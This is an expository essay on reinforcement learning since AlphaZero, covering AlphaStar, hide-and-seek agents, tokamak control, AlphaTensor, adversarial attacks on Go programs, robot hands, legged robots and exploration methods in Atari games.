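*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. To discover aircraft, it would have to carry out a long, precise sequence of steps by chance. Even then it would use the aircraft badly and lose, so the reward would push it back to ground units.

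They therefore began by training a network to predict what players in the top 22% did in 971,000 recorded games. That network alone ranked above 84% of human players. They then trained it further with RL, using a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The human games still influenced this stage, because the program was penalized when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating network, and in some games it received a bonus for following a build order taken from a human player.

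In a simplified test on one map, an agent with all this human help reached an Elo rating of 1,540. An agent without any of it reached 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. A longer run might have narrowed the gap, but AlphaStar is not pure RL, since human games made it a good amateur before RL raised it to the top level.

StarCraft strategies can also beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that only plays its current self may keep relearning the same few strategies. DeepMind therefore trained its agents in a league, saving frozen copies of them during training, almost 900 by the end, and using these as opponents. The main agents, the ones meant to play people, most often faced the frozen copies they found hardest to beat. Each copy was chosen in proportion to a weight of $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the agent's chance of beating it. With $p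 = 1$ and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so the hardest one appears in 60% of the games against the three.

The league also contained exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses. Main exploiters trained only against the current main agents, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. Adding both raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824 in the simplified test.

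The full league of twelve agents trained for 44 days, each on 32 TPUs. AlphaStar then played on the game's public server under anonymous accounts, with limits on how fast it could act. It ranked above 99.8% of players and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) claims this was a first for AI in a popular esport without game restrictions, which fairly distinguishes it from OpenAI Five's restricted games. Vinyals and colleagues caution that the games did not measure how well AlphaStar would perform against someone who played it repeatedly.

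### Hide-and-seek

Sutskever had hoped that self-play in a rich enough world would produce skills that carry over to other tasks. OpenAI ran an experiment close to that idea. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers into a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders got a head start in each game. They scored +1 at each moment when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. Neither team scored directly for using the boxes or ramps.

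At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. About 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and within another 10 million the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the area. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, which the researchers had not expected. Agents in this simulator can move themselves even when they aren't touching the ground, so a seeker that holds on to the box beneath it takes the box with it. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

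This is good evidence that competition can give agents tasks that no designer wrote down. It is weaker evidence for Sutskever's claim that competing agents must become more intelligent without bound. Baker and colleagues thought the agents would probably not get past the sixth strategy in this environment, because its objects allow only a limited number of tricks.

They also tested whether skills transferred to five new tasks with the same objects, controls and observations. They compared agents that had learned hide-and-seek with agents that started from scratch and agents that had explored freely in search of novelty. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better at three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at keeping count of boxes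 that had moved out of sight. They also learned to build a shelter around an object a little more slowly than agents starting from scratch, although hiders do something similar in the game.

Baker and colleagues suspected that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse separately. The shelter result is the most discouraging of the five because hundreds of millions of practice games gave the agents no advantage at a closely related task in the same simulated world.

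### Plasma and matrix multiplication

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic coils to confine a very hot plasma, with the aim of producing energy from nuclear fusion. Engineers normally design separate controllers for the coils and must redo much of the work for each new plasma shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these controllers with a single network that controlled all 19 coils of TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland.

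The researchers specified the plasma current, position and outline they wanted at each moment and turned these into a reward. They then trained a policy in a physics simulator. The simulator was slow for RL, so they chose an algorithm that makes good use of limited data. They used a large network to estimate value during training and a small one for the policy, which had to issue commands 10,000 times a second. They also varied the plasma's properties from run to run, added noise and delays to the measurements, and stopped any run that entered conditions they knew the simulator modelled badly.

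The policy then worked on the real machine without further training. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the policy after 87 milliseconds. In the first test the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 0.75 centimetres in the plasma's outline, against goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. Other policies produced several shapes of scientific interest and held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds.

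Georgescu (2022), in *Machine learning helps control tokamak plasmas*, noted that traditional methods can also produce such configurations, but with more work. The gain was therefore that controllers took less effort to design. The result is still impressive because the policy had to work on a physical machine, which was possible because physicists had good enough equations. DeepMind has kept working on the problem and released a plasma simulator, TORAX, in May 2024, according to a later update to its *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022).

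AlphaTensor, another DeepMind program, was much closer to AlphaZero. The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. The mathematician Volker Strassen found in 1969 that seven are enough. A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so using his method on both the blocks and the numbers inside them takes 49 multiplications instead of 64, and the saving grows with the size of the matrices.

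Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for these algorithms into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional block of numbers, called a tensor, that records which products go into each entry of the answer. For 2×2 matrices, it contains eight ones and the rest are zeros. Each move subtracts a pattern that corresponds to one multiplication, and the aim is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. The ordinary method removes the ones individually in eight moves, while Strassen's method needs seven because it changes several numbers at a time. Any finished game gives a provably correct algorithm.

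DeepMind (2022) reported that AlphaTensor started with no knowledge of existing algorithms for matrix multiplication, rediscovered Strassen's, and found faster ones than anyone had known. But it had a network designed for this problem, synthetic training data and a way to exploit the problem's symmetries, so Marcus's point about built-in equipment applies here too. The trade publication ActuIA reports that algorithms tuned to particular chips multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than the usual ones. Communications of the ACM nevertheless described the results as "more theoretical than practical at this point".

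### Protein folding

DeepMind had been more interested in protein folding than in either of these problems. Shortly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, Hassabis told Silver, "I'm telling you, we can solve protein folding", according to Fortune's (2020) description of documentary footage. *DeepMind's Superpowerful AI Sets Its Sights on Drug Discovery* (Bloomberg, 2017) reports that in October 2017 Hassabis planned to apply an algorithm based on AlphaGo Zero to real-world problems, starting with protein folding.

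DeepMind succeeded with AlphaFold 2 in November 2020, but that system learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already determined by experiment, and it used no self-play. The first AlphaFold, from 2018, did not use self-play either. It predicted structures by gradient descent, adjusting them step by step to reduce an error (DeepMind, 2022).

Hassabis was right that protein structure prediction was within reach, and deserves credit for saying so early. The plan to solve it with AlphaGo Zero's approach was wrong, or at least unnecessary, because biologists already had a large collection of known structures that a network could learn from directly, without trial and error. AlphaFold 2 is strong evidence of what deep learning can do, but it isn't a success for self-play.

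### How weak play beat superhuman Go programs

In November 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) showed that the approach had a weakness even in Go. The researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program that learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

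The attacker did not play good Go. In its best-known trick, it lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved, and loses a huge group of stones. The trick also worked against other superhuman programs that the attacker had never trained against, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

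Sutskever had argued that in self-play an opponent immediately uses any trick against you, but the opponent has to find the trick first. A copy of the learner shares its blind spots, so if both sides misjudge rings of stones, neither has much reason to build or attack one. This is probably why the weakness remained after millions of games. AlphaStar's exploiters were meant to address the same problem.

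The weakness has been hard to fix. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo trained against the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports on three defences, one of which replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer in case convolution was the cause. Ring attacks still worked against all three. Such a fault ought to be easy to fix in Go, because the programs are far better than people on average and a player loses nothing by becoming harder to trick.

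AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score measured its strength against an opponent designed to play well. KataGo is still far better than any person at ordinary Go. But the attack on KataGo is a reason to be careful with the other results, since the public had only four days to study OpenAI Five, and AlphaStar's opponents did not know they were playing it.

### Which of the original conditions held?

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero relied on a fast simulator, a clear result, two opposing players with no hidden information, and an opponent of equal strength. The later programs worked with only some of these conditions.

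| Program | Simulator | Automatic score | Two opposed sides, nothing hidden | Matching opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | The game itself | Winning, plus points set by hand | Opposed sides, but a partly hidden map | Yes |
| AlphaStar | The game itself | Winning, plus bonuses for human-like strategy | Opposed sides, but a partly hidden map | Yes, with exploiters added |
| Hide-and-seek | Simulated physics | Who can see whom | Opposed sides, but a limited view | Yes |
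| Plasma control | Simulated physics, fairly slow | Written for each experiment | No opponent, and indirect measurements | No |
| AlphaTensor | Exact arithmetic | Number of moves | No opponent, nothing hidden | No |

All five had a simulator and a score that a computer could calculate. The simulator did not have to be fast if enough copies of it could run at once. OpenAI ran its Dota games at about half normal speed because that let it run more than twice as many in parallel. RL could now handle hidden information, and two of the programs had no opponent, so it had come a considerable way in five years.

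The approach made much less progress towards agents that can do more than one thing. DeepMind trained a separate main agent for each StarCraft race and a separate policy for each plasma demonstration. AlphaTensor only searched for ways to multiply matrices. Of these five projects, only hide-and-seek seriously tested a trained agent on different tasks, and the earlier training helped only a little.

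OpenAI's Dota project also reused what an agent had learned. The game and the network kept changing during the ten months of training, and each time OpenAI carried over the trained network instead of starting again. It did this more than twenty times, calling the process surgery, and saved a great deal of time. OpenAI later trained a new agent from scratch on the final version of the game, using about a fifth as much computing power, and the new agent won more than 98% of its games against the one that had beaten the world champions.

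## What happened to the expectation that robotics would be solved?

OpenAI tested its robotics forecast on a five-fingered hand, using the same training software that produced its Dota 2 agents. Sutskever had expected a robot hand to do one of three tricks by the end of 2017, and robotics as a whole to be solved by July 2020. In October 2019 OpenAI showed a hand turning the faces of a Rubik's cube, but it restored a fully scrambled cube in only two of ten trials. A year later OpenAI decided to give up robotics research. Walking went much better. Four-legged robots trained in simulation were soon crossing snow, stairs and mountain paths.

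### Turning a block

The Shadow Dexterous Hand has been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because it is hard to control. It has 24 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used RL to make the hand turn a block in its palm. In each trial, the hand had to turn the block to one target orientation after another. The trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets.

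At each step the policy received the reward

$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

where $d_t$ is the angle between the block's orientation and the target before the move, and $d_{t+1}$ is the angle after it. Reaching a target earned 5 more points and dropping the block cost 20. A block counted as on target within 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees. If it started 1.5 radians away, bringing it to that limit earned 1.1 points for the turning and 5 for the success, so one drop cost more than three successes.

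Deep RL needs millions of samples, and the physical hand was slow and often broke, so the policy had to learn in a simulator. The simulator was only a rough copy of the hand. It turned the joints directly, whereas tendons pull the real fingers, and it treated every surface as rigid, whereas the real hand's surfaces give a little on contact. Roboticists call this mismatch the reality gap. A policy can come to depend on the simulator's errors and then fail on the real robot.

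Domain randomisation works around the gap by training the policy in many different simulated worlds instead of trying to build one accurate world. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) had used it for images in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to locate objects in simulated scenes with random, unrealistic textures, and it then located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They reasoned that if the simulated scenes vary enough, the real world may look to the network like "just another variation".

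Andrychowicz and colleagues randomised the physics as well. They measured the real hand to find sensible central values, and the program drew a new set of values around these for each simulated trial. The block's size varied by up to 5% either way, friction by 30% and masses by 50%. The program also added effects that the simulator lacked, such as delays, slack in the motors and small random pushes on the block. A separate network, which located the block from camera images, trained on scenes with random lighting, materials and camera positions.

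The policy never received the random values, so it had to either act in a way that suited all of them or work them out during the trial. It could work them out because its network had a memory. After the policy had handled a block for five seconds, the contents of that memory were enough to tell, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

This variety made learning much slower. The policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task in the plain simulator and about 100 years with everything randomised, which took 50 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors.

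The randomisation was necessary. In ten trials on the real hand, the fully randomised policy reached a median of 13 targets in a row. The median was 2 for a policy trained without random physics and 0 for one trained with no randomisation. Even the fully randomised policy did much worse on the real hand than in simulation, where its median was 50. Its trials on the real hand ranged from 1 target to 50.

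Other shapes were harder. With an octagonal prism the median was 5, even after further training on that shape. With a sphere the hand never managed more than a few turns in a row, although rotating balls in the palm was one of the three tricks in Sutskever's forecast.

### Solving a Rubik's cube

OpenAI could not simulate a Rubik's cube accurately because its parts slide and jam against one another. Choosing the ranges for randomising the simulation by hand had also taken months of tuning for the block. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) had a program choose the ranges instead, a procedure called automatic domain randomisation.

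1. Every setting of the simulator, such as the cube's size, starts at a single value based on measurements of the real equipment.
2. Now and then the program fixes one setting at the top or bottom of its current range, varies the others at random, and counts how many targets the policy reaches.
3. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, the program moves that end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, the program moves the end back in.
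4. The rest of the time, the program draws all the settings at random from their current ranges and trains the policy on the result.

Training therefore gets harder only as fast as the policy improves, much as an opponent in self-play gets stronger as the player does. By the end, the simulated cube's width ranged from 49 to 66 millimetres, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

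Akkaya and colleagues measured how wide the ranges had become with

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of settings and $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the two ends of the range for setting $i$. If every range doubles in width, $\mathcal{H}$ rises by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. It was −0.084 for a policy trained for two weeks and 0.479 for the best policy, so the best policy's ranges were typically about three-quarters wider.

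For the test, the hand started with a solved cube and applied a standard scramble, which is as hard as undoing one. The scramble took 26 face turns and 17 flips that brought a new face to the top, for a total of 43 steps. Each policy had ten trials with the same scramble.

| Training | How the system read the face angles | Average steps completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
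| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors inside the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Two successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 3% to 56%. However, this scramble was close to the hardest possible, and almost all cubes need fewer than 26 face turns.

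The table does not show how much of the gain came from the wider ranges, because the better policies also trained longer and with more computing power. In an experiment with the block, where both policies trained for the same amount of time, the policy with automatic ranges reached a median of 11.5 targets on the real hand, compared with 1 for the policy with hand-set ranges.

Training the cube policy took several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, less than OpenAI Five's 40,000 years but roughly 130 times what the block had needed. The resulting policy could move the fingers well enough to turn and flip a cube, and it often recovered from mistakes. If the hand turned the wrong face, it usually turned it back and tried again. The hand also kept making some progress when researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together or poked it with a plush giraffe, though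 they did not measure how much.

An ordinary program called the Kociemba solver calculated the moves needed to solve the puzzle, and the policy only carried them out. Akkaya and colleagues said so openly and described the problem as one of sensing and control. The hand also depended on a cage with three cameras and a motion-capture system that tracked its fingertips, and it did best with a modified cube that reported its face angles by Bluetooth.

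The work on the cube also showed how fragile the block result had been. When OpenAI reran the 2018 block policy after changing the hand and the simulator, the median fell from 13 targets to 2. The best policy with automatic ranges reached 42 on the same task, but the older policy's drop is still worrying for anyone who hoped to train a robot once and use it for years, since parts wear out and have to be replaced.

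### Learning to grasp on physical robots

Google avoided the reality gap by training on physical robots. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used seven robot arms, which made 580,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins over four months, in about 800 robot-hours. The reward was 1 if the gripper ended up holding an object above a certain height and 0 otherwise, with a penalty of 0.05 for each step to encourage speed. The robot checked the result by dropping the object and comparing camera images, so nobody had to label the attempts.

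The method, QT-Opt, trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the total reward the robot will collect if it sees image $s$ and makes movement $a$. After each recorded movement, the estimate moves towards

$$r + \gamma\,V(s')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the best movement available from the next image, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for slightly less. Suppose an arm moves closer to a cup, the next image has a value of 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target is then $-0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.67$. Approaching the cup gets credit before the robot has picked anything up. To choose a movement, the program tries 64 random candidates, keeps the six with the highest estimates and samples another 64 around those.

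This method can reuse old attempts, including those by earlier policies. The algorithm OpenAI used for the hand requires fresh experience after each update, and collecting it on seven arms would have been impractical.

After another 28,000 attempts with the latest policy, the arms succeeded in 96% of 714 test grasps on objects they had never handled. An earlier method trained on 900,000 grasps achieved 78%. The policy also learned useful tricks, such as knocking over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up. However, it emptied a crowded bin of 28 objects within 30 attempts in only two of five trials.

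QT-Opt is good evidence that RL can work on physical robots and cope with new objects. However, it did not start from random play, because a random policy would almost never have picked anything up. A hand-written script with a success rate of 15–30% gathered the first data, and the learned policy took over once it succeeded 50% of the time. The robots also learned only one skill, grasping, which suits RL because a camera can check the result and the robot can try again a few seconds later. Kalashnikov and colleagues hoped to extend the method to other skills, but a task like cooking a meal allows far fewer attempts per hour and is much harder to check automatically.

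### The end of OpenAI's robotics team

In July 2021 Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who had led the robotics work, said on a podcast that he had disbanded the team. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat, in *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, that the company had made the decision in October 2020. That was three months after the date by which Sutskever had expected robotics to be solved.

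Zaremba's main reason was a lack of data. VentureBeat quoted him as saying that there are "actually plenty of domains that are very, very rich with data", and robotics was not one of them. When OpenAI set up the team, it had expected to get very far with reinforcement learning and data that its systems generated for themselves. He had since come to think that pretraining gave a model "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'", which is obviously not a measured figure, and that other techniques might follow.

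In the fuller transcript of the Weights & Biases podcast *What could make AI conscious?*, he said the field might get around the lack of data by finding a natural way to collect a lot of it from robots, or by building powerful models of video. But video needed far more computing power than text, and a very large model might be too slow to control a robot in real time. OpenAI preferred fields with one or two such problems to robotics, which had several.

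Zaremba still believed in the approach behind the robotic hand and said that a robotics company should probably have carried on, but OpenAI's aim was AGI. Cost may also have contributed to the decision to stop, since VentureBeat noted that robotics research is expensive. OpenAI continued to work on RL. Its spokesperson said that RL with human feedback, where people's judgements supply the reward, was producing faster progress.

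The closure of OpenAI's robotics team is weak evidence that RL could not work for robots, but strong evidence about what OpenAI had expected. The people who had been most confident in self-generated data had tried it for several years and found something they thought was better.

Some roboticists doubted that the hand had needed so much learning. In the comments on the trade-press report *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021), a reader named Oliver Brock posted videos of what he described as similar manipulation "without learning, without data". His videos were not a controlled comparison, but OpenAI's results did not rule out a simpler solution.

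### Why walking worked better

On the same podcast, Zaremba dismissed simulated humanoids as a test of progress, because people had made them walk for years and "none of it works in reality". His claim was already out of date for four-legged robots.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained policies for ANYmal, a robot about the size of a medium dog. They simulated its body with standard physics, which works well for rigid parts joined by good bearings. The motors were harder to simulate because electronics, software delays and springs affect how a joint responds to a command. They recorded how the real motors behaved, trained a small network to predict the force each motor would produce, and put that network inside the simulator.

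The simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time on a single personal computer, and no training session took longer than 11 hours. Each session therefore used at most about 15 months of simulated experience, compared with 100 years for the block and 13,000 for the cube. The policies worked on the real robot without further training. ANYmal followed speed commands more accurately than with its best earlier controller, beat its previous speed record by 25% and learned to get up after a fall.

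Three years later, *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) added a map of the ground ahead. Such maps are often wrong outdoors, where tall grass looks solid and snow can leave the map blank. The team first trained a teacher policy that had access to the exact shape of the simulated ground, then trained a student policy to imitate the teacher using only a faulty map and the robot's sense of its own body. The student learned to use the map when it was reliable and to rely on body sense when it was not.

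ANYmal did not fall in any of the outdoor tests, which included snow, stairs and caves. It completed a 2.2-kilometre hiking loop in the Swiss Alps in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner's suggested time for people, and stopped only for a loose shoe and new batteries. This is an impressive success for sim-to-real training and counts against the claim that RL failed in robotics.

Walking and handling objects probably differ most in what the simulator has to get right. A walking robot always has the same body, so engineers can measure it once, and it touches the ground mainly with its feet. A hand touches an object in many places at once, with soft fingertips, and every new object has its own weight, friction and moving parts. OpenAI could record how the motors in its robot hand behaved, but those recordings would not have described a new object.

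Walking is easier to specify than manipulation. Walking at a commanded speed means the same thing on grass as on stairs, so one kind of reward works in many places, whereas opening a jar and folding a shirt would each need their own. Mistakes are also less serious, because a robot that slips can often catch itself with the next step, while dropping a cube ends the trial. ANYmal's policy was also given a direction and speed, so it only had to move the legs and did not have to choose a destination or plan a route.

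### Pretrained models, and robotics in 2026

A robot that could find a knife and a carrot in a familiar kitchen would fail in a different one, according to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Learn Better if We Teach Them the Basics*. Google's SayCan, from 2022, used a language model to supply some of the missing general knowledge, such as that sponges are useful for spills. When someone asked for help with a spilled drink, the model suggested steps from a library of 700 trained motions, such as picking up the can or fetching a sponge. The robot could carry out only the motions in that library.

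Karthik Narasimhan and Anirudha Majumdar of Princeton tested a similar idea on a robot arm. Using tool descriptions from language models, it learned to use almost every new tool faster and better than programs that learned by exploration alone. When someone half-jokingly told Fei Xia, a Google researcher on SayCan, that robotics had reached its "robot GPT" moment, he answered, "We're not there yet". Language models can suggest wrong actions, and text contains little about how hard to grip a wet glass.

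Google's RT-1, also from 2022, learned the movements themselves by imitating demonstrations in which people steered the robots. Many laboratories now extend this approach by building vision-language-action models. These start from a network pretrained on images and text, and learn from demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some groups then train the model further with RL, so RL starts with a robot that can already do something instead of one that moves at random.

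RL in simulation is still the main method for some skills. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, calls it the "workhorse" for turning objects in the hand and for skills that require careful control of force, because these are hard for people to demonstrate. The methods descend directly from those used for OpenAI's hand. *DeXtreme* (2022) describes a hand that turns a block in an open laboratory instead of a cage. It can turn the block to any orientation, whereas earlier work kept a flat face pointing up. The survey also covers newer systems that turn unfamiliar shapes with the palm facing down.

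Walking robots have kept improving, and they too now start with a prior. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) describes a robot that learns a set of movement skills from data and then uses RL to combine them. A single policy running on the robot's own computer lets it cross stairs, hurdles, gaps and fallen branches. Its speed peaks at 6 metres per second in drops from a height, while ANYmal's 2022 policy walked at 1.2 metres per second.

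Language models now also do some of the training design. In Eureka, a language model writes reward functions, tests them in simulation and improves the best ones. Its rewards beat those of human experts in 83% of 29 simulated tasks, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*. Using one of these rewards, a simulated Shadow Hand learned to spin a pen, another of Sutskever's three tricks.

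## Did agents learn to act in open worlds and on computers?

Software looked like an easier place than robotics to try RL outside board games, because websites, office programs and large video games need no robot body and a laboratory can run many copies at once. But a booking website has no opponent that improves along with the agent, and a player in an open world such as Minecraft can pursue almost any goal. On computers, agents that started from random play got little further than simple browser tasks, and language-model agents now do this kind of work. In games, RL eventually reached some targets that had looked out of range, usually with help from human play or special features of the simulator. The main exception is DreamerV3, which in 2023 collected diamonds in Minecraft without human examples.

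### Turning the computer into a game

In December 2016, ten months before DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI released Universe, a platform that let an agent use a computer much as a person does, by viewing the screen's pixels and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI's launch post, *Universe* (2016), describes the goal as a single agent that could use its past experience to master unfamiliar environments quickly. In his newsletter issue *OpenAI reveals its Universe, DeepMind figures out catastrophic forgetting*, Jack Clark (2016) wrote that AI's new battleground was becoming environments and computation rather than fixed datasets.

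Universe came with about a thousand environments, most of them small browser games written in Flash. Only 100 of the Flash games had a reward. Each game stored its score differently, so OpenAI trained a separate network to read the score off the screen, which Go doesn't require. Unlike Go, the games also ran in real time, and an agent's reaction took about 150 milliseconds to take effect over the public internet.

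An agent learned a fast version of the game Pong in an hour and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to +21, while people playing at that speed scored −11. Reinforcement learning also worked on several racing games. Some browser tasks posed hard exploration problems, which OpenAI solved by training agents to imitate recordings of people instead.

The browser tasks became a separate project. For *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write questions that a website could answer and to record how they found the answers. The researchers saved the web traffic so that agents could practise on a stable copy of each site. Agents trained by imitation and RL could do a range of these tasks, but the paper concluded that the gap between agents and humans "remains large" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*).

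A single wrong click can spoil a flight booking, so an agent that clicks at random almost never completes one and has little success to learn from. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018), Liu, Guu and colleagues turned human demonstrations into outlines, such as "click a text box, then type", and let the agent try only actions that fit an outline. Their method was more than a hundred times more data-efficient than plain imitation, but it still needed human demonstrations.

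OpenAI later retired Universe in favour of Gym Retro, a library of console games that run in emulators. An emulator can run faster than real time, report an exact score and restart from a saved point, so the change restored several conditions that were missing from Universe. Shunyu Yao, who later worked on computer-using agents at OpenAI, has argued that what Universe lacked was prior knowledge.

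### Three ways to explore *Montezuma's Revenge*

*Montezuma's Revenge*, the game of ladders and keys on which MuZero scored 0, became the standard test of exploration. Salimans and Chen (2018) reported in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that random actions earn a reward there about once in half a million steps. They got around this with one recording of a successful game. The agent first practised from a point near the end of the recording, and once it could finish from there, they moved the starting point further back.

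Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, did without a recording by paying the agent for seeing new things. They used two neural networks. The first, $f$, has random parameters that never change, so it turns each screen $x$ into an arbitrary list of numbers. The second, $\hat f$, learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent has seen. The agent's bonus is the prediction error:

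$$i_t = \lVert \hat f(x_t;\theta) - f(x_t) \rVert^2$$

When the agent has visited a room thousands of times, $\hat f$ has been trained on it so often that its error, and therefore the bonus, is close to zero. In a new room the error is large, so the agent is rewarded for going there even if the game awards no points. The training reward is the game's own reward plus this bonus.

Earlier methods had instead rewarded agents for failing to predict what would happen next. Such an agent can get stuck in front of anything random, like a television showing static, because it never learns to predict what will appear. When Burda and colleagues tried this kind of reward, their agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so the agent could never predict whether its next step would take it through the door. The random network's output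 depends only on the current screen, which removes this source of error.

With the new bonus, the agent averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* after about 2 billion frames, or roughly a year of continuous play. That beat the human average, while the same learning algorithm without a bonus scored 2,497. But on *Pitfall!*, another game with rare rewards, the agent found no positive reward. It also rarely finished the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has four keys and six doors. Each key works only once, and the player must save two for the last two doors. Opening an easier door earns points at once, and the bonus for novelty was too small to make the agent wait. Burda and colleagues concluded that their method handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not long-term plans.

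Go-Explore scored far higher by remembering where it had been. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argued that other agents lose track of promising places or fail to get back to them, because they keep trying random actions on the way. Their program works as follows:

1. It shrinks each screen to a coarse image and treats screens that then look alike as one "cell". For every cell it keeps the best route found so far.
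2. It picks a cell, favouring promising ones, and returns there by loading a saved state of the simulator.
3. It takes 100 random steps from that point and adds any new cells to the archive.
4. Once it has good routes, it trains a neural network on them by the method of Salimans and Chen, with random disturbances added so that the network can't simply memorise a sequence of buttons.

This version averaged 43,791 points. Another version defined its cells by the room, the player's position, the level and the keys in hand, which the researchers had picked as important. It averaged 1.7 million points, more than the human record of 1.2 million. A physical robot can't load saved states, so Ecoffet and colleagues also trained an agent that had to walk back to each cell. It averaged 97,728 points, about twenty times the human average, though it also used the hand-picked information.

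Go-Explore also worked on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and got a reward only for succeeding. A standard RL algorithm earned no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found solutions, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials. But it again loaded saved states and used cells that people had designed for the task.

DeepMind wanted one set of methods that could handle every Atari game. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, trained a family of 32 policies for each game. Policy $j$ learns from the reward

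$$r_{j,t} = r^e_t + \beta_j\, r^i_t$$

where $r^e$ is the game's reward, $r^i$ is a novelty bonus that builds on random network distillation, and $\beta_j$ sets how much the policy cares about novelty. The policies also differ in how much weight they give to rewards far in the future. A separate program keeps track of which policies have been scoring well and uses those more often, so a game can get a lot of exploration early in training and less later on.

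Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, while MuZero had done so on 51. Agent57 passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames. The last game was *Skiing*, where the penalty for missing a gate arrives only at the end of the run, and it took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play. Two years later, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) described an agent that reached the same milestone with 390 million frames per game, about 75 days of play. That is a 200-fold improvement in sample efficiency, though 75 days is still a long time to learn an Atari game.

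| Method | Average score on *Montezuma's Revenge* | Special help |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0 | None |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | Novelty bonus |
| Agent57 | 9,352 | Novelty bonus and 32 policies |
| Go-Explore, coarse images | 43,791 | Saved simulator states |
| Go-Explore, walking back | 97,728 | Hand-picked game information |
| Go-Explore, fullest version | 1,731,645 | Saved states and hand-picked information |
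| Average human | 4,753 | |

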